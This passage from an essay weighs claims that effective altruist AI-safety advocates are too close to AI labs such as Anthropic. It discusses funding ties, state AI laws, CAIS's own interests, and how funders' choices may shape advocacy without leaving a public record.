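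The investments, the staff donations and the careers of people like Karnofsky all support Williams's claim that the advocates and the labs are close. The word "stop" in his title is also partly fair, because EA-funded groups helped pass SB 53, and neither it nor the New York and Illinois laws that followed can stop a company from building or releasing a dangerous model. But the groups had asked for more in California and New York, and governors and hostile companies greatly influenced the result. To blame the ties to the labs, Williams would need to show that groups without them would have won stronger laws. Public Citizen and the unions, which lack those ties, have not won such laws either.

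Williams's publisher, CAIS, is also a party to the dispute. The article appeared in its online magazine, AI Frontiers, on 19 November, the day after CAIS organised the MisAnthropic Statement. CAIS has also received money from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. Its head, Dan Hendrycks, has argued in the magazine that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with happy AI systems. He and his colleagues therefore have a philosophical disagreement with effective altruism, and they would gain influence if people outside the movement took over the campaign for AI safety.

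This evidence counts somewhat against the strongest version of Williams's claim, though it doesn't prove him wrong. CAIS grew on EA money and was still free to publish an attack on the movement. A defender of Williams could answer that CAIS became so outspoken only after Open Philanthropy had stopped funding it.

People within effective altruism have answered parts of the charge in other settings. Moskovitz says he invested to promote safety and has given up the profit. Berger expects Coefficient to grow but not to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". The Anthropic employee who defended the company on the EA Forum observed that much of the strongest opposition to it comes from people associated with the movement. This last point is the most persuasive, because anyone can check it against what the groups have published. Moskovitz addresses only his own motives, not those of the unnamed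 nonprofit, and Berger is making a forecast that can't be checked yet.

Shultz makes almost the opposite complaint to Williams's, that effective altruism has gained power through Anthropic, which has made many people with EA sympathies very rich. Dario Amodei was involved with GiveWell from 2008, and in a 2010 post on its blog he weighed whether to give $10,000 to fight tuberculosis in adults or to vaccinate children in Africa. He had these ideas long before he had a company to protect. The same friendships and donations could therefore mean that the movement has influenced the lab, that the lab has influenced the movement, or both. Anthropic's support for outside audits in Illinois might be an example of the movement's influence on the lab.

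### What leaves no record

Most of this evidence concerns existing groups and statements people have made. If ties to the labs matter mainly through their effect on who gets funded or hired, much of that effect won't appear in the public record.

Donors can shift the balance of advocacy by choosing which groups to fund, even if no group changes its position. Suppose they receive 20 proposals for new advocacy groups, ten favoring licensing and ten favoring disclosure rules, and fund two of the first kind and six of the second. A researcher who compares the eight groups' early and late statements finds no softening, yet only a quarter of the funded groups want licensing, compared with half of the applicants. The donors may have chosen the better-run groups, or they may have disliked licensing because they owned shares. Only the rejected proposals could help show which explanation is right,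 and funders seldom publish them.

The influence of career hopes is just as hard to trace. An analyst who hopes to join Anthropic may leave a harsh paragraph out of a report, and a student may never apply to a campaign group for fear of becoming unemployable, but neither has to tell anyone. Outsiders also can't tell whether a group kept quiet about a bill to please a donor or because it had no staff to spare.

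These gaps do not entitle critics to assume capture. If criticism of Anthropic counts as a token gesture and silence counts as proof of the company's influence, no evidence could disprove the theory. Some of the missing evidence is obtainable. Funders could publish anonymous summaries of the proposals they reject, and the couple's spokesman could name the nonprofit that holds their shares. Researchers could also copy Megan Ming Francis's method by recording what each group demands before the new money arrives. They have until about spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees will first be able to give away most of their shares.
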